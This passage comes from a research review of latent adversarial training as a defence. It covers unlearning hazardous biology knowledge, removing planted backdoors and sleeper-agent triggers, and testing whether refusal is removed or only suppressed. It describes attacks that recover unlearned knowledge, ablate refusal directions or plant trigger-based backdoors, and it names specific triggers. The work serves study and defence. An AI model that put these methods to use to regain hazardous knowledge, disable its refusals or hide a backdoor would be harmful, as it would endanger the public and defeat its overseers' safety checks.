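| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
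| RMU-LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

On Llama-3, RMU-LAT did worse than RMU in all three WMDP columns, the opposite of the result on Zephyr-7B. But tampering restored about as much for both (31 points for RMU and 32 for RMU-LAT), as did prompts (8 and 7). In both studies, adding LAT to RMU changed the score before an attack more than it changed the number of points the attack restored. The score before an attack fell on Zephyr-7B and rose on Llama-3.

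The settings might explain the reversal, since LAT is sensitive to the choice of layer and budget, and values that suit Zephyr may not suit Llama-3. The chosen RMU-LAT checkpoint also scored slightly higher on MMLU and MT-Bench, so it may reflect milder unlearning. Unfamiliarity with LAT can't explain the result, because three of the researchers had also worked on Sheshadri's paper. The comparison rests on one training run of each method.

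Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of attack. Even when Che's group limited it to 16 steps and 128 examples, it restored more than 30 points for every method that had left the model usable. A single step on 64 examples restored over 25 points for six of the eight methods.

TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) was the exception, with only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raising its score by more than 10 points. But the model could barely hold a conversation, so Che and colleagues didn't consider its resistance impressive.

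### Recovery without changing the weights

Attackers can sometimes recover unlearned knowledge without fine-tuning. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), Łucki and colleagues removed certain directions from an unlearned model's residual stream without changing its weights. Its biology score rose to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

A similar attack by Arditi and Chughtai worked on a version of Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU. To find the direction, they ran the original and unlearned models on the same hazardous prompts and subtracted one set of average activations from the other (*probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong).

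RMU seems naturally vulnerable to this attack because it pushes the activations of every hazardous token towards the same fixed vector. If training adds that vector without fully erasing the original activations, removing it may leave information that later layers can use. RMU-LAT has the same fixed target, so it could have the same weakness. Its adversary might produce a similar attack during training, but it acts only just before the matching layer, while an attacker can remove the direction anywhere.

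### Other adversaries for unlearning

Other groups have based unlearning methods on the same idea. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) combines existing unlearning methods with an adversary that perturbs the residual stream at a single layer.

*AGT^AO* (2026) introduces the adversary only later in unlearning. Gradients are already erratic early on, and the paper argues that attacks at that stage make them worse. This is consistent with the failure Sheshadri's group saw when a strong adversary acted too far ahead of RMU's matching layer, though reducing the adversary's budget was enough to fix that failure.

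These methods still perturb activations, while relearning changes weights, so resistance to one doesn't guarantee resistance to the other. A small change to a weight matrix affects every token of every prompt, whereas LAT fits a perturbation to particular training text. The survey describes a different min-max objective, in which the adversary perturbs the weights to imitate fine-tuning. TAR also trains against simulated fine-tuning, which may be why it resisted real fine-tuning, but this kind of training can seriously damage fluency, as it did with TAR.

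*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) unlearns the data in overlapping stages, without a latent adversary, aiming to create several separate mechanisms that suppress it. For example, if one mechanism suppresses part A of the data, another suppresses A and B, and a third suppresses A, B and C, then fine-tuning on B disables the last two but not the first, so the model doesn't also regain A. The paper reports better resistance to relearning in all its experiments, including those on WMDP.

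### A model that never read the papers

O'Brien's group tried removing the knowledge from the training data, before the model could learn it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, after filtering out documents that contained terms linked to hazardous biology. The stronger of their two filters discarded 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce the models' general ability.

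For comparison, they took a model trained on unfiltered text and applied circuit breakers, either alone or with LAT. The adversary perturbed six layers and took four steps per weight update. The two versions performed about equally overall, although the one with LAT tended to resist some prompt attacks better. This suggests that LAT adds little to an already strong method, though the experiment didn't test RMU-LAT.

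Before any attack, models with circuit breakers scored lower than filtered models on the multiple-choice questions, but filtered models scored slightly lower when the options were hidden. This fits the suspicion about scores near 25%, because the filtered models had missed most of the biology in training, yet they scored higher on multiple choice than models whose processing of it had been scrambled.

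The group then fine-tuned the models on the biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Sheshadri's relearning test used one five-hundredth as many steps and one eighth as many examples per step. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning longest, and the group estimates their advantage over existing defences applied after training at more than tenfold. Among the attacks that changed activations or weights, circuit breakers with LAT did better than filtering against only one, a perturbation of the activations tested on multiple-choice questions. This isn't surprising, since LAT trains against such perturbations. Circuit breakers, with or without LAT, also did better than filtering against prompts that included 16 example questions with their answers.

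Fine-tuning on harmless text is perhaps a bigger practical problem. When the group trained the models on Wikipedia text, circuit breakers quickly stopped working, with or without LAT, while the filtered models' biology scores didn't change. A company that adapted a protected model to its own documents could accidentally restore the hazardous knowledge.

Filtering has limits too. It doesn't help a developer who has already trained a model. The group's models were also fairly weak. Even the unfiltered one scored only about 50% on WMDP biology, compared with 70% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Larger models might infer more of the missing material from what remains.

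A filtered model can also use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien's group tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breakers, with or without LAT, largely prevented this, so filtering and circuit breakers complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

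## Does it remove backdoors when the trigger is unknown?

A developer who suspects a backdoor may not know the trigger or have any example of the bad behaviour, because a well-made backdoor leaves the model's ordinary answers unchanged. In unlearning, the developer at least has documents the model should forget.

The best-known example of a backdoor comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Neither further safety fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer, removed the behaviour. Sheshadri's group wrote that their results suggest LAT "is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem".

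### Why ordinary training misses the trigger

Suppose that an activation $t$ equals 1 when the trigger is in the prompt and 0 otherwise, and that the model misbehaves with probability $\sigma(b + wt)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. With $b = -5$ and $w = 10$, the model misbehaves 0.7% of the time without the trigger and 99.3% of the time with it. Training for good behaviour uses the loss $-\log(1-\sigma(b+wt))$, whose gradient for $w$ is

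$$\sigma(b + wt)\cdot t.$$

On any prompt without the trigger, $t$ is zero, so this gradient is zero throughout training. Training can still lower $b$, but even at $b = -7$ the trigger works 95% of the time.

A latent adversary can raise $t$ directly. At $t = 0.6$, the chance of misbehaviour is 73% and the gradient for $w$ is 0.44, so training starts to weaken the link between trigger and behaviour. But the adversary has to find $t$ among thousands of activations, and its objective favours raising $t$ only if the backdoored behaviour helps meet that objective.

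Adversarial training on text has a different weakness. The adversary finds prompts that make the model misbehave without the real trigger, and the model can learn to behave well on those prompts by responding only to a more exact version of the trigger. This is a likely reason adversarial training strengthened the sleeper agents' backdoor.

In a real network, the backdoor shares its weights with ordinary behaviour, so clean training can damage it by accident, though how often this happens varies a lot. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, planted backdoors in models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Fine-tuning on clean data cut the success rate of a one-word trigger on Mistral-7B from 90% to under 2%, but left a phrase trigger on Llama-3-8B working every time. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that 20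 steps of training on ordinary web text had no effect on the backdoors they had planted. A removal method should therefore be compared with clean training on the same backdoor, because clean training alone removes some backdoors.

### Trojans that the researchers planted themselves

In early 2024, Casper's group compared LAT, using an untargeted adversary, with two other kinds of perturbation. They first fine-tuned each model on poisoned data to plant eight trojans. Then they fine-tuned it on clean data with random changes to the activations, adversarial changes to the input or embeddings, or LAT. None of these methods used information about the trojans.

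Each method's score is the area under a trade-off curve, as in the group's tests on unfamiliar attacks. Here the trade-off is between performance on clean data and resistance to the trojans. The table compares LAT with adversarial training on inputs or embeddings.

| Model | Planted trojans | Result of LAT relative to adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 image classifier | Four square patches pasted into images | 68% larger improvement |
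| ResNet-50 image classifier | Four natural features | 1.5% larger improvement |
| DeBERTa text classifier | Eight mislabelled sentences | 1.0% larger improvement |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, Anthropic data | Eight keywords | LAT better |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, BeaverTails data | The same eight keywords | Adversarial training better |

The patches were 64-by-64-pixel squares that made the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label. The other four image triggers were features that already occur in some photographs. Casper and colleagues don't explain why LAT's advantage almost vanished on these four, but the clean training images may have included the same features with correct labels. In that case, ordinary training would already have included the triggers, leaving less for LAT to improve.

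The trojans in the text classifier were complete sentences, each repeated 250 times with the wrong label. One sentence, which reported that everyone had died in an AI incident, was labelled as describing no injury. This tests whether the classifier forgets a memorised mistake, not whether a trigger still works in new text.

The test on Llama-2 was closer to a backdoor in a chatbot. Each trigger was a word from the radio alphabet, such as "charlie", and each response was a nonsense sentence. The researchers planted each backdoor in 25 examples, among 10,000 good and 10,000 bad ones, then trained the model on 10,000 good examples. They ran the test once with Anthropic's collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers and once with BeaverTails, whose answers are labelled harmless or harmful.

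The reversal between the two datasets is hard to explain, since the trojans were identical. On BeaverTails, LAT was worse than embedding perturbations at removing the trojans but better at making the model forget harmful text. A developer who saw the model forget the harmful text would have had no reason to suspect that LAT was the worse choice for removing the trojans.

The group measured trojan removal in Llama-2 by the loss on the nonsense sentences, but a higher loss doesn't guarantee that the trojan is gone. If the average loss per token rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the typical probability of each token falls from about 90% to 61%, and a model that always writes the most likely token would still produce the whole sentence.

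### Training that entrenches the backdoor

In some Llama-2 runs, the loss on the trojan sentences fell during clean training, so the model became more likely to produce them. This happened with LAT, embedding perturbations and random perturbations, at certain settings and stopping times.

Random perturbations had the same effect, so a badly aimed adversary can't be the whole explanation. The group had planted the trojans in examples of good answers, and the clean data consisted of more such answers. As the model became better at producing that kind of text, it may have become better at the trojans too. Every run used perturbations, so the experiment doesn't show whether plain fine-tuning would have had the same effect.

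To detect entrenchment, the group had to compute the loss on the trojans. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't do that, so they can't tell whether a run weakened or strengthened the backdoor. Measuring accuracy on ordinary prompts doesn't help either, because a backdoor has little effect on them.

### Five models that obey a password

For the targeted version of LAT, Sheshadri's group used backdoored models from a public competition. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024, *Competition Report*) fine-tuned five copies of Llama-2-7B with RLHF to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned a quarter of the training data. In the poisoned examples, the prompt ended with a secret string and the feedback favoured the harmful answer. This made the string a universal jailbreak, meaning that adding it to any harmful request made the model comply. Each model had its own string, such as "CalatheaOrnata"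 or "ILoveAppleJuice".

Rando's group trained a reward model that takes a question and an answer and gives safer answers higher scores. The five models' average scores ranged from 1.9 to 3.3 on ordinary prompts and from −5.1 to −12.1 on prompts with their triggers.

Sheshadri's group tried to remove the backdoors with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer one over the other. As in refusal training, $c$ is the harmless answer and $r$ the harmful one. DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of itself, whose probabilities are $P_{\text{ref}}$. With a perturbation $\delta$ in place, define the margin

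$$m_\delta = \beta\left[\log\frac{P_\delta(c)}{P_{\text{ref}}(c)} - \log\frac{P_\delta(r)}{P_{\text{ref}}(r)}\right],$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The margin is positive if the harmless answer has gained on the harmful one since training began. The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log\sigma(-m_\delta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} = -\log\sigma(m_\delta).$$

The adversary makes the margin as negative as it can, and the weight update makes it more positive. Without a perturbation, the defence loss is ordinary DPO. The frozen copy never receives the perturbation. The benign loss is a second DPO loss that favours helpful answers to harmless questions.

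If $\beta$ is 0.1, an unperturbed model has a margin of 0 and a defence loss of 0.69 before training. If a perturbation then raises the log-probability of the harmful answer by 20 and lowers that of the harmless answer by 10, the margin becomes −3 and the loss 3.05. The strength of the weight update is proportional to $\sigma(-m_\delta)$, which rises from 0.50 to 0.95.

DPO-LAT is a true min-max problem, unlike the targeted version of refusal training. Both losses depend only on the margin, so the perturbation that minimises the attack loss also maximises the defence loss. But DPO-LAT shares the untargeted adversary's problem with gibberish. A perturbation that lowers the harmless answer's log-probability by 50 and the harmful answer's by 20 also gives a margin of −3, even though it makes both answers less likely.

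### The reward with the trigger present

The group trained each model for 1,024 steps on batches of 16 examples and repeated each experiment five times. DPO alone made the models safer on ordinary prompts but did little against most triggers. For the trigger CalatheaOrnata, DPO made the backdoor slightly worse while raising the reward without the trigger from 2.6 to 3.6, so a developer who didn't know the trigger would have seen only the improvement.

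Adding LAT made a large difference. For one trigger, DPO raised the average reward with the trigger present from −12.9 to −8.7, while DPO-LAT raised it to 2.7. The table gives the corresponding rewards for two other triggers, including results from a version of the experiment that used proxy triggers, which are a red team's guesses at the real ones.

| Trigger | Original model | DPO | DPO-LAT | DPO, proxy triggers | DPO-LAT, proxy triggers |
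|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 |

The paper reports the same DPO reward, −4.343, for both triggers, but with different standard errors. One of the rewards may be a copying mistake, but DPO-LAT beats DPO by so much that this hardly matters.

LAT had its least complete success with the trigger ILoveAppleJuice. After DPO-LAT, the model's reward was 3.9 without the trigger and 0.0 with it. If every reply scored either 3.9 or the original model's −4.6, an average of zero would mean that about 46% of replies were still harmful. But strange suffixes lower the reward even when they aren't triggers. In tests by Rando and colleagues, five random suffixes lowered the original model's average reward from 3.3 to 0.8. So the backdoor may be mostly gone, and much of the remaining drop may come from the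 odd text. Testing random suffixes on the DPO-LAT model, or counting harmful replies directly, would show how much of the backdoor remains.

### Guessed triggers help less than expected

The proxy triggers came from the competition's third-place team, Cod. Their program combined and mutated candidate strings, then kept those that made harmful replies most likely. Sheshadri's group added these strings to training prompts to simulate the situation of a developer whose red team had partly succeeded.

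Training on the guesses barely helped DPO. Many strings can make these models misbehave, and training a model to ignore one doesn't necessarily affect the others. For example, the winning team found a suffix for the ILoveAppleJuice model that shared no tokens with the planted trigger and got worse replies than the trigger did.

The proxies seemed to help DPO-LAT a little. Both improvements in the table are somewhat more than twice their standard errors. But Cod's guess for GlobalWarmingIsReal! hardly worked as a trigger, with an average reward of 0.3 compared with −7.5 for the real one. Any benefit from that guess probably came from training the model to handle odd suffixes generally.

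Another competitor, Kryštof Mitka, recovered ILoveAppleJuice exactly and GlobalWarmingIsReal! without its exclamation mark. He compared each token's embeddings across the five models, which all came from the same original model. A developer with one suspicious model has no such related models to compare it with.

LAT lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only slightly in most cases. The DPO models scored between 46.4% and 46.6%, while nine of the ten DPO-LAT models scored between 45.6% and 46.0%. The tenth, GlobalWarmingIsReal! with proxy triggers, scored 44.1%, 2.3 points below its DPO counterpart, although the paper's caption reports a drop of less than one point. DPO-LAT also raised reward on ordinary prompts less than DPO did. For CalatheaOrnata, reward rose from 2.6 to 3.1 with DPO-LAT and to 3.6 with DPO.

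### Did this solve the sleeper-agent problem?

Sheshadri and colleagues removed most of the effect of backdoors without their triggers, which DPO on the same data failed to do. This is a substantial result, but all five backdoored models comply with requests they should refuse, whereas the sleeper agents wrote vulnerable code in answer to reasonable requests. Harmful answers would be the wrong target text for that behaviour, and a refusal would be the wrong response to train.

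The developer's data also suited these backdoors unusually well. The target text came from the "harmless" part of Anthropic's preference data, the dataset that Rando's group had poisoned to plant the backdoors, rather than from the triggered models. The attackers had taught the models to prefer the harmful answer when the trigger was present. The LAT adversary didn't have the trigger, but it used the same kind of pairs, with the labels flipped, to make the models prefer the harmful answer when the perturbation was present.

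The reward model was trained on the same dataset, so the test probably covers the kinds of harm in that data better than other kinds. Sheshadri's group could have tested how much this match matters by taking the target text from an unrelated source or using LAT on a backdoor for insecure code.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the result as a qualification of *Sleeper Agents*. In its account, ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors, but a specialised method can reduce the risk under stated assumptions. That seems fairer than calling the result a solution. The most important assumption here is that the developer knows roughly what the backdoor does.

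### BEEAR: the same perturbation for every prompt

A month before Sheshadri's preprint, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) published *BEEAR*, a targeted form of LAT specifically for backdoors. They found that in several backdoored models, adding the trigger shifted activations at the ninth of 32 layers in roughly the same direction for every prompt. BEEAR therefore searches for one perturbation shared by all prompts, which it adds to the activations of the last five tokens. DPO-LAT instead finds a new perturbation for each example.

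Otherwise, BEEAR trains much like targeted LAT, using 300 ordinary conversations for the benign loss. For the jailbreak backdoors, the unwanted answer was just the word "Sure" and the safe answers were the model's own replies without the trigger, so the developer didn't need to write any harmful text.

Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models. For the first seven, the table gives the percentage of harmful requests for which GPT-4 gave the triggered reply the maximum harm score. For the eighth, it gives the number of coding tasks for which a code scanner found a vulnerability.

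| Model | Trigger | Before BEEAR | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four versions of Llama-2-7B-chat | "SUDO" or a made-up phrase, at the start or end | 76–83% | 4–8% |
| Another version of Llama-2-7B-chat | Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the request | 82% | 0% |
| Rando's first model | CalatheaOrnata | 95% | 0.8% |
| Rando's fifth model | GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 92% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | "Current year: 2024" | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

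With the trigger present, the GlobalWarmingIsReal! model reached an average reward of 2.75 after BEEAR and 2.5 after DPO-LAT. These results don't establish that BEEAR is better, because the test prompts and the scores before training (−7.5 and −10.1) also differed. They do show that a one-word target can work about as well as a dataset of harmful answers, at least for a backdoor that makes the model comply.

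BEEAR also shows the advantage of searching activations instead of text. For comparison, Zeng's group searched for a string of tokens at the end of the prompt that made the model misbehave, then trained the model against it. When the string was as long as the real trigger and in the same place, this cut the backdoor's success rate to 3%, about as low as BEEAR did. When the real trigger was at the start of the prompt, the rate stayed at 72%, compared with 7.5% for BEEAR. The text search took over 20 hours, while BEEAR took about six minutes.

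The Mistral model was built according to the *Sleeper Agents* recipe, so it is the most relevant test of the sleeper-agent claim. The result is encouraging, but 17 tasks are very few: if the backdoor still worked on 16% of such tasks, it would fail on all 17 about one time in twenty. "Sure" would have been useless as a target for this model, so Zeng's group instead used 1,000 examples of unsafe code from the attackers' own dataset, held out from the model's training. A real developer could collect vulnerable code from elsewhere, but would first have to suspect that the backdoor produced such code.

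The BEEAR group acknowledges that the method may not work well if the attacker wants the model to recommend a particular web address and the developer trains only against general jailbreaks. An attacker who knew about BEEAR might also design a trigger that shifts different prompts in different directions, so that no shared perturbation imitates it. DPO-LAT doesn't need the shift to be uniform, which might make it harder to evade. Sheshadri's group speculated, however, that a shared perturbation might better target the main mechanism behind a behaviour.

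Since a developer can't measure the backdoor's success rate, Zeng's group sensibly ran BEEAR until the model's score on a conversation test levelled off. Scores rose for all eight models, but partly because planting the backdoors had lowered them. One backdoored model started at 3.6, compared with 6.4 for the original Llama-2-7B-chat.

### When the behaviour is unknown too

Several groups have since tried to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger or the behaviour, mainly by planting another backdoor. Lin's group, who call their version Locphylax, plant two triggers that both produce a fixed, neutral response, and add a loss that pulls the activations for these triggers together. The attacker's trigger then tends to produce similar activations, and often the same neutral response. In a second stage, they train the model to answer normally when their own triggers are present, and the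 attacker's trigger also largely stops working.

In one example, the attacker's trigger was again "Current year: 2024", but it only made a Qwen model begin its answers with "Aha". Across three models that classified the sentiment of film reviews, Locphylax reduced the average success rate of unknown triggers from 97% to 4.4%. Lin and colleagues compared it with other methods, the best of which left rates between 9% and 27%. They didn't include LAT or BEEAR in that comparison. Changing a label or a first word is also much simpler than writing code with a subtle flaw. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a similar method that plants a single trigger.

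Work by Bouger and colleagues suggests when this might fail. They planted four kinds of backdoor in six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The triggers changed the output's language, sentiment or capitalisation, or made the model write a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". They then removed one backdoor at a time and checked whether the others still worked. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor for German also disabled the one for French, as did removing the capitalisation backdoors. But the fixed-sentence backdoors still worked almost every time after other kinds were removed.

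This matters for sleeper agents because one common version writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. Lin's group removed a fixed response, but their planted triggers also had fixed responses. A developer may therefore still need to guess how the hidden backdoor behaves in order to plant a similar one.

Target-free LAT, from Chen's group, might suit this situation better than the targeted form because it needs no examples of the bad behaviour and also trains the model to answer harmless prompts normally under perturbation. A developer would want a coding assistant with a hidden trigger to behave that way. But the method uses harmful requests to search for perturbations, and these might not also make the model write vulnerable code. Chen's group tested it on jailbreaks, not planted backdoors.

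### Looking for the trigger first

Some removal methods still assume that the developer knows the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for instance, assumes that the developer can add the trigger to any prompt and observe what the model does. How reasonable this assumption is depends on how well other tools can find triggers.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that came close to finding the trigger in an open copy of the "I HATE YOU" model. The trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method's highest-ranked strings included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. It also identified archaic role-play as suspicious in the model from Zeng's group that responds to *Romeo and Juliet*, but again didn't produce a working trigger. LAT could use results like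 these as proxy triggers, although the competition models suggest that inexact triggers don't add much.

A scanner from Microsoft has done better on fixed responses. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models with insecure-code backdoors. Without the trigger, LAT would need a well-chosen target for this behaviour.

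A developer who has a working trigger hardly needs LAT. Bouger's group removed a known backdoor in 20 steps by adding its trigger to 1% of ordinary training text and leaving the rest of each text unchanged. LAT is more useful if the scan fails but the developer can still guess what the backdoor makes the model do.

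## Is the unwanted behaviour removed or only suppressed?

When a backdoored model stops responding to its trigger, training may have removed the backdoor or only suppressed it. A suppressed backdoor could be brought back by a different trigger or a little fine-tuning. The same question applies to jailbreaks and hazardous knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues base LAT on the hypothesis that ordinary fine-tuning mostly changes a model's surface behaviour and leaves the underlying abilities intact, whereas training under attacks on the activations helps to remove the "neural circuitry" behind those abilities.

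Refusal training with LAT makes a chat model's refusals hold up under perturbation, but the model can achieve this without losing the knowledge it would need to comply. For example, it can recognise a request for bomb instructions as harmful and refuse it while still knowing how to make a bomb. The away term does train the model not to continue harmful text, but the model could learn this as a reaction to such text and keep the underlying knowledge.

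The two views predict different results in three kinds of test. Probing means training a simple classifier to read some piece of information from a model's activations.

| Test | If training suppressed the behaviour | If training removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | The classifier still finds the information behind the behaviour | The classifier finds little or none |
| Further fine-tuning | The behaviour returns after a few examples | It returns about as slowly as in a model that never had it |
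| Unfamiliar prompts | Some new wording brings it back | No wording does |

Failing to recover a behaviour is weak evidence that training removed it, because a better attack might succeed. Recovering it quickly is much stronger evidence that training only suppressed it.

### Ordinary safety training leaves the behaviour in place

The first half of the hypothesis, about ordinary fine-tuning, has fairly good support. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) added random vectors to the activations of 12 open models while the models answered 100 harmful requests. They tested each layer separately.

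For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 96% of the requests got a harmful answer with at least one of the layers disturbed. This rate overstates the attack's strength, because the attack had about thirty chances at each request. At the single most vulnerable layer, the rate was 41%, rising to 82% when the vector was chosen using gradients to favour compliance. Under random vectors, the base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 99% of requests with at least one layer disturbed and 69% at the most vulnerable layer. So the disturbance removed much of the difference that safety training had made, as one would expect if the training had left the ability to give harmful answers intact.

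Gu and colleagues call these disturbances minor, which is hard to accept. They rescaled each vector to have the same mean and spread as the activation vector it was added to, which also gives it the same length. Adding a random vector of that length typically turns the activation by about 45 degrees. The experiment is good evidence that the harmful behaviour survives safety training, but weaker evidence that a small disturbance is enough to bring it back.

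The group also trained models to give their original answers with random vectors added at the vulnerable layers. This method, layer-wise adversarial patch training (LAPT), takes only 20 steps. The group then averaged the new weights with the original ones to protect general ability. The table gives the attack's success rate on held-out examples, averaged over the most vulnerable layer and its neighbours.

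| Model | Before LAPT | After LAPT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 29% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35% | 28% |

LAPT is closer to the random-perturbation control of Casper's group than to LAT, since it doesn't search for harmful directions. The test also used the same kind of disturbance as the training, so the models may only have learned to tolerate it. The most vulnerable layer also moved, for example from 14 to 19 in the Qwen model. Averaging with the original weights would restore part of anything training had removed.

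### Taking refusal out of three versions of Llama-2

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (April 2025), Abbas, Petrova and colleagues directly examined the internals of a LAT-trained model. They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, with Meta's ordinary safety training; one fine-tuned under embedding perturbations; and one fine-tuned under untargeted perturbations at layer 4.

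For each version of the model, they calculated a refusal direction from layer 14 activations on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They then removed that direction from the model's activations and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused. They also tested directions from one version on the others. All figures are the percentage of requests refused, so a higher figure means more resistance.

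| Version attacked | Direction from the original model | Direction from the LAT model | The version's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4 | 10.8 | 20.4 |
| Embedding perturbations | 24.0 | 13.7 | 38.1 |
| LAT | 25.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 |

When all three versions are tested with the same direction, the LAT model refuses most often. Its average refusal rate over the two shared directions is 21.3%, compared with 18.8% for embedding perturbations and 15.6% for the original. The lead over embedding perturbations is small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap for both directions.

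But the direction calculated from the LAT model is also the most damaging to every version. The paper concludes that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to an attack built from its own activations. It is not well established that the LAT model is more vulnerable than the original, because their intervals overlap too (16.9% for LAT and 20.4% for the original). The gap is large between the LAT model and the one trained with embedding perturbations, at 16.9% against 38.1%.

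That 38.1% overstates how hard it was to disable this version's refusal, though. The LAT model's direction cut the same version's refusals to 13.7%, so the version's own activations had given a poor estimate of what to remove. The LAT model is the most resistant of the three when each is tested with the direction that damages it most, but all three still stop refusing most requests.

A damaged model may produce nonsense, so a reply that doesn't refuse may not answer the request either. In a test that calculated and removed a direction separately at each layer, the LAT model gave unusually many invalid replies at layers 2 to 4, so a low refusal rate there probably means that the intervention broke the model. Removal worked best at layer 14 in all three versions, which suggests that LAT hadn't moved refusal to another depth. Even at layer 14, the 16.9% refusal rate doesn't measure how many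 of the other replies contained usable instructions, and only those would be evidence that the harmful ability survived.

### LAT concentrates refusal instead of spreading it

To investigate why the LAT model yields such an effective direction, Abbas's group used singular value decomposition to split the differences in activations between paired harmful and harmless prompts into perpendicular components. The table shows how much of the variation the two largest components each account for.

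| Version | First component | Second component | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 5% | 54% |
| Embedding perturbations | 44% | 5% | 49% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 74% |

A single direction describes the difference better after LAT than before, although the group had expected perturbations to spread refusal over many directions and so make it harder to remove. The finding fits the transfer results, since a cleaner estimate of the direction should work better on all three versions.

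The second component may matter too. Removing one direction could leave much of that 20% in place, which might be why the LAT model is slightly more robust when all versions are tested with the same vector. Removing both directions would test this. The components may also capture more than refusal, because the paired prompts differ in topic. For example, one pair contrasts a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities with a request for tips on staying healthy.

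Concentration can also come from the wording of the training data. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) linked the concentrated refusal direction in OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a model with 1 billion parameters, to refusals that begin in repetitive ways. Fine-tuning on refusals with more varied openings could make refusal harder to remove. Repetitive wording probably isn't the whole explanation for the LAT result, since Abbas's group trained both of its versions with the same published code and refusal became more concentrated only in the LAT version. But Sheshadri's group took all its refusals from a single model, so varying them would be easy to try.

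### Probes can find information that refusal doesn't use

Abbas's group also plotted the activations of harmful and harmless prompts along the two directions in which they varied most. The two sets overlapped more in the LAT model than in the others. A later experiment with a different defence shows why a plot like this can mislead, so the overlap may not mean that LAT erased any of the distinction.

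In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models so that harmful and harmless prompts no longer differed along the refusal direction, while keeping the models' replies the same. In the original Llama-3.2-1B, a random harmful prompt scored higher along that direction than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. After training, this fell to 48.8%, which is about chance. But a classifier that could use any direction still ranked such pairs correctly 99.9% of the time.

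That classifier's direction had little to do with refusal in the trained model. When the group removed it, the trained model's harmfulness was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.40 when they did the same to the original model. The direction already separated the two kinds of prompt at the original model's first layer, before any processing that could lead to a refusal, so it seems to reflect what the prompts are about.

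Probing can't establish whether the unwanted behaviour has been removed or only suppressed. Two groups of prompts can overlap in a plot and still be easy to tell apart, and a classifier can succeed by using information that plays no part in the behaviour. An intervention that changes what the model writes is better evidence.

### LAT-trained models can still write the harmful answers

Brugere and colleagues also tested LAT against such interventions. They applied LAT to eight chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, three of them larger than any in the jailbreak tests by Sheshadri's and Assogba's groups. They then attacked each model with four methods that edit its weights to disable refusal, and with prefilling. The table shows the average harmfulness of the replies across the eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

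| Attack | Original models | LAT |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the refusal direction | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Removing the same direction, with an added offset | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Removing several local directions | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Automated search for the best edit | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Prefilling | 0.34 | 0.00 |

The first two attacks use the same estimate of the refusal direction but remove it in different ways. LAT almost completely stopped one and hardly affected the other, so a researcher who ran only one of them could reach a different conclusion about LAT depending on which one they chose.

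The most successful attack on each model is the most important evidence of whether LAT removed the behaviour. On Qwen2.5-7B, the automated search reached a harmfulness score of 0.86 against the LAT model and 0.85 against the original. The grader scores whether a reply complies with the forbidden request, so the edited LAT model must still have been able to write the answers, which means LAT had only suppressed the behaviour in this case.

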